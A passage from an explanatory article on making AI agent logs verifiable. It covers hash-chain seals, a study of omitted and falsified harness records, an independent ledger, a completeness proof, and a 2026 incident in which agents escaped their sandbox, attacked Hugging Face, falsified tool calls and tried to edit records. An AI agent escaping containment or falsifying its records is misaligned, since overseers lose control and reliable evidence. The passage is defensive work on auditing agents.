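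Derived keys make this harder. Deleting k(12,37) achieves nothing, because the company can derive it again from K(12). Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore say that the company must destroy or replace the key material for the batch. But the company can also derive K(12) again from the master secret, so it would have to encrypt every payload it wants to keep under a new secret and then destroy the old one. Giving each event an independent random key would be simpler. For 100,000 events, these keys would take up about 3 megabytes, and the company could delete any one without affecting the others.

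Destroying the key doesn't erase a payload that an auditor has already decrypted. The record also still shows the tool's name and the time. If the company refused only one applicant on a certain afternoon, an entry for the tool "send refusal" may be enough to identify that person. The company could delete this record too and keep only its hash. The Merkle tree needs only the hash, so the proofs for the other 99 events in the batch would still work.

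Whether destroying the keys counts as erasure under the GDPR is unsettled. Bindschaedler and colleagues think it depends on the jurisdiction, how long the company keeps its records, and whether someone can still link the remaining metadata to a person. They offer key destruction as a practical measure and do not claim that it satisfies the law. A company that used unsalted hashes would be in a weaker position, because anyone could still recover a short value, such as "refused", from its hash after the key was destroyed.

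## Whether a sealed record is complete and true: tests on AI agents

An event that the software never recorded leaves no trace in the log, whereas a record whose key has been destroyed still leaves its hash. If the tool runner orders desks without logging the purchase, the next recorded event takes the next number, and every hash chain and anchored root remains valid.

The harness is the software that runs an AI agent, calls tools for it and determines what goes into the record. A seal is a hash chain, root or signature that the writer of a record computes over it. The seal protects integrity, meaning that nobody has changed the record since. An auditor also needs the record to be complete, meaning that the harness recorded everything that happened, and needs the entries to be true. Schneier and Kelsey had already conceded that their scheme couldn't protect what a machine writes after an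 attacker takes control of it.

In *Hearsay*, a September 2026 preprint, Dai, Yang and colleagues measured how much this matters with the harnesses that programmers use today. The title compares a record that only its writer vouches for to hearsay in court.

### Sixteen frameworks and 28 false records

The team first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, to see whether any keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the framework itself. None does. Three keep a log that the framework only adds to, and one of these computes a checksum over it. The other thirteen have no such log.

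A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for every verdict. A model from another company agreed on fifteen of the sixteen frameworks and gave the last one partial credit. Human annotators did not recheck these verdicts. On other properties, they agreed with the model in 26 of 33 cases, just short of the 80% standard set by Dai and colleagues. The team therefore made no claims about those properties. The audit leaves out products without public source code, such as Claude Code.

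Next, the team added a hash chain to the record of aider, a programming agent, and made aider write false records. In 14 runs, aider left out a reply from the language model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs because aider hashed whatever it wrote.

Records can also lose content without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, a widely used research harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, without recording the reply or the rejection. It also leaves out of the record any reply that contains an argument it rejects. With GPT-5.5 as the model, the released version of SWE-agent lost tool calls in 19 of 28 runs, and each record looked complete. Among 365 unaltered records from five harnesses, the team found 33 that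 would mislead a reader, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. The other four harnesses seem to have kept mostly faithful records, but an auditor couldn't have known that from the records alone.

### What a careful reader notices

To find out whether readers can spot a bad record, Dai and colleagues ran the five harnesses (aider, cline, opencode, SWE-agent and mini-swe-agent) on fourteen programming tasks. Eight tasks recreated failures from real production systems, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a public collection of software faults. They tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in all five harnesses (140 runs each) and GPT-5.5 in three (84 runs). Each combination of model and harness tried each task twice, for at most seven minutes per attempt.

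Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro then read the records, and human volunteers repeated parts of the exercise. With each record, readers received the failing test's output from before the run and the changes to the code at the end. The benchmark produced both, so they didn't depend on the harness. The models had to list the agent's steps, name the fault, and judge whether anyone had altered the record.

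The records made faults much easier to find. On the runs that Claude drove, Claude named the fault in 91% of cases, DeepSeek in 81% and Gemini in 74%. Given only the final code, none exceeded 17%. A majority of five human readers named the fault in 11 of the 14 tasks. These rates may be somewhat high, because human graders who rechecked a sample were stricter than the models that did the grading.

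The models were much worse at judging their own evidence. They had to quote the passages behind their answers and classify each as either the agent's own words or evidence beyond them. Claude classified about 87% of its quotations as evidence beyond the agent's words, but a program that looked up who had written each passage put only 69% in that group. For DeepSeek the figures were about 94% and 48%, and for Gemini about 96% and 41%. Between 4% and 15% of the quotations did not appear in the material. A company that has a model review its logs should therefore not rely on the model's claim that its findings are supported by more than the agent's own words.

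For the question about altered records, the team took 115 records and removed, changed or added one entry in a copy of each. They refined these changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could no longer pick out the altered one more often than chance. Clumsier forgeries would be easier to spot. Each reader then saw one version at a time:

| Reader | Altered copies called altered | Unaltered originals called altered |
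|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Humans, majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found most of the alterations, but it also flagged two in five of the genuine records. Claude flagged only 5% of the genuine records but missed half of the alterations. Even a 5% false alarm rate is a problem when forgeries are rare. If somebody has altered ten of a company's 1,000 records, Claude would flag about five of those and about 50 genuine ones.

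Omissions were the hardest to notice. When asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude doubted 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply and 5 of 13 faithful ones. DeepSeek doubted 8 of the 14 with a missing reply and 11 of 14 faithful ones, so neither model could tell the two kinds apart. Claude flagged all 14 records with an invented sentence, but when asked only what had happened in the run, it quoted that sentence every time as the agent's own report.

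### A second writer outside the harness

A harness has to call a language model, and it has to run programs and change files. Dai and colleagues placed a separate program at both points to log every request to the model, every reply, every process that starts and every file that changes. The harness cannot write to this second log, which the team calls the ledger.

A program then compares the harness's record with the ledger in both directions. Most tool results appear in both, because the harness sends them to the model with its next request. In the purchasing system, such a comparison might give:

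| Entry | In the ledger | In the harness's record | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| order laptops, €8,000 | yes | yes | match |
| order desks, €300 | yes | no | omission |
| supplier promises delivery on Friday | no | yes | invented or changed |

Each record format needs a rule of 15 to 26 lines that splits the file into entries, and a short list of exemptions for text that the harness legitimately writes. The rest of the system is about 230 lines of code.

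The comparison found all 28 falsehoods in aider's records. It also found 98 of the 115 alterations in the runs Claude drove, but the team had used those runs to write the rules. The later tests are closer to an auditor's situation because the program checked one unfamiliar record at a time.

| Runs | Omissions found | Inventions found | Changes found | All alterations found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
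| DeepSeek, five harnesses | 43 of 44 | 38 of 43 | 28 of 28 | 109 of 115 |
| GPT-5.5, three harnesses | 29 of 30 | 19 of 19 | 16 of 17 | 64 of 66 |

False alarms on the DeepSeek runs are harder to judge. With the exemptions the team had named in advance, the program flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. Most of those 37 ended with a tool result that the harness had recorded but never sent back to the model, so the ledger contained no copy of it. With more exemptions, the program flagged only one record, but the team wrote some of the extra exemptions after reading the records.

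All rules for the GPT-5.5 runs were therefore set before the first run. The check for invented or changed text flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions flagged 15 of them, each because SWE-agent had in fact lost tool calls. In later runs with cline and opencode under the same rules, the program found 52 of 56 alterations and again flagged no unaltered record for invented or changed text.

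This is a strong result for a small test, but zero false alarms in 84 records is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3.5%, which would mean about 17 a day for a company with 500 runs a day. In an adversarial test, a model given the rules got some fabrications past the original check but none past a repaired version.

The operator runs the ledger and could rewrite it along with the harness's record. But the company that provides the language model often keeps its own copies of requests and replies. The team retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched the ledger byte for byte. Those copies cover only calls to the model, so an operator could still falsify the ledger's account of programs and files unless someone else holds a copy of that too.

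A harness can also mislead the model. In 14 more runs, the team changed failing test output to a pass before it reached the model or the record, so the ledger's log of model traffic contained the same false line. But the ledger also recorded the test program's exit code, the number a program returns to report success or failure. Checking this code revealed the false result in all 11 runs that had a failure to hide, and caused no false alarms in 14 honest runs.

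An exit code would show that the purchasing system's ordering program had finished normally, but not what price the supplier quoted. The last tool result of a run never returns to the model, so the comparison can miss a change to it. The check for inventions doesn't cover the prompts that a harness writes. The whole study used short programming tasks and a single operator. The team registered 59 predictions for its later experiments, and 45 came true.

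### One unapproved email, and all the others

Companies make claims about every action of a certain kind. In Zhao's invented example, a firm says that a person approves every external email. To check such a claim, an auditor has to know which policy and version it refers to, which actions and period it covers, which records would settle it and who writes them, and how to reach a verdict. Zhao therefore narrows the claim to say that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of the firm's policy. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve a permission for the recipient and attachment before the email goes out.

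Three separate systems keep the records. The agent writes its own log, the authorization server logs permissions, and the mail gateway, which every external email has to pass, logs deliveries. The auditor looks at four emails:

| Email | What the records contain | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| tx-19 | The server logged a matching permission four seconds before the gateway logged the delivery. | complies |
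| tx-23 | Somebody confirmed the email in the chat window, but the server's complete log has no permission for it. | violates the policy |
| tx-31 | The agent's log names no permission, and the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. | undecidable |
| Fourth email | The gateway logged a delivery from the agent's account, but the agent's log has no entry and the server has no permission. | undecidable |

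Email tx-23 refutes the claim about March, whatever the missing records contain. To confirm the claim, the auditor would have to match every delivery in a complete gateway log with a permission. Finding tx-19 in order does not show that the other deliveries had permission.

The refutation still depends on the server's log being complete for the time before tx-23. If the firm had also lost that part of the log, the auditor could not have ruled out a permission, and so could not have called the email a violation. The fourth email remains unresolved because the agent may have sent it outside its logged path, its log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the agent's account.

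Zhao supports this with a short proof. Suppose the agent's log contains two emails, both sent with permission. In one possible history, the agent sent only those two. In another, it also sent a third without permission and left it out of the log. The auditor sees the same log in both cases, so any rule for judging it gives the same verdict. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history, and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first. Signing the log or giving an outside party its root every hour makes no difference, because the log and its roots are the same in both. Proving that the log is unaltered therefore can't show that it is complete. The auditor needs a record that would differ between the two histories, such as the gateway's.

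The proof assumes that independent writers record accurately, and that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them. Aider's false records show that a harness can invent entries, although a firm has little reason to invent violations of its own policy. The independence of the other two systems, the gateway and the server, is a bigger practical problem. In the example, different teams of the same firm run all three systems, and Zhao assumes that the audited team can't control the other two. That may satisfy the firm's internal auditor, but a customer in a dispute with the firm might want a record kept by someone outside the firm. Zhao made up all the records for teaching and did not test the method on a real system.

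The purchasing company could claim that a manager approved every order above €5,000 in June. The €8,000 laptop order would refute this if the approval records for June are complete. To support the claim, the auditor could match each large payment on the bank's list, which the company doesn't write, with an approval. This works if the agents can pay only from that account. If they can also buy on credit, the auditor needs the suppliers' invoices as well.

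### What investigators recovered after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators had to reconstruct the agents' actions from records that the agents had partly written and, in some cases, falsified.

Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had connected the attack with OpenAI. The company had reconstructed a timeline from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but it did not know which language model was behind them. In a later technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face put the number at about 17,600, which covers only the actions it was "able to recover". The company had found the agents'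 logs on a code sandbox the agents used, and it matched the actions in them with logs from its own platform. It deciphered most, but not all, of the encrypted data the agents had sent.

Records from both companies were needed to link the attack to OpenAI. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the attack. Its investigators had also found the same account and the network name of an OpenAI server. Because each company had kept its records without knowing about the other's, the match was much more convincing than either log alone.

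OpenAI then invited outside researchers to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what three researchers found in six days at OpenAI. Two were from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They had about 1,300 transcripts of agent runs and more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board the agents had improvised.

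METR could estimate how much was missing from the transcripts only because it also had the message board. The researchers picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. From this, METR concluded that the transcripts covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. Some gaps arose when an agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, reset and wiped the latest part of the transcript. Other transcripts seemed to end too early. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the researchers reconstructed approximate times and checked their method against 20 exact ones from OpenAI.

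At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained tool calls that the agents had falsified. In one, a command that should have returned "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". All the cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler falsifications and found none, but METR acknowledges that sufficiently good tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

The researchers could not read everything, so they had agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. METR found no sign that the agents had lied about the transcripts, but was not confident that it would have noticed. Dai and colleagues measured the same weakness in model readers.

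### Why seals still matter

METR also couldn't rule out that agents had edited or deleted messages on the board. It saw several agents try but saw none succeed. But by 19 July, agents had administrator rights on the system that held the board, and OpenAI copied the messages a day later. If OpenAI had sent a root of the board's messages to an outside party every hour, the researchers could have checked whether anyone had changed a message after the hour in which it appeared. The roots wouldn't have restored what the container resets wiped out or exposed the falsified tool calls, which were already false when they entered the transcripts.

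Records also need seals when an auditor compares them with each other. Suppose an auditor plans to compare the purchasing harness's record for June with a ledger that the same company runs. Without roots held outside the company, the company could add the missing desk order to the record, or delete it from the ledger, and the two would match. Dai and colleagues therefore link the ledger's entries in a hash chain and have a public service time-stamp the latest one. A small program also copies the harness's record as the harness writes it, so a later edit to the file shows up.

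In Zhao's email example, nobody outside the firm held a root of the agent's log, so the firm could have removed the fourth email in April and resealed the log. An auditor with a root from 31 March still wouldn't know who sent that email, but the firm could no longer add an entry for it with a convenient explanation.

Even a false entry can be useful evidence once its author can't withdraw it. Suppose the purchasing company and its supplier send each other a root over their order records every evening, and a month later they disagree about the price of the laptops. The roots can't show which price the two agents agreed on, but each side can hold the other to the figure it recorded on the day of the order.
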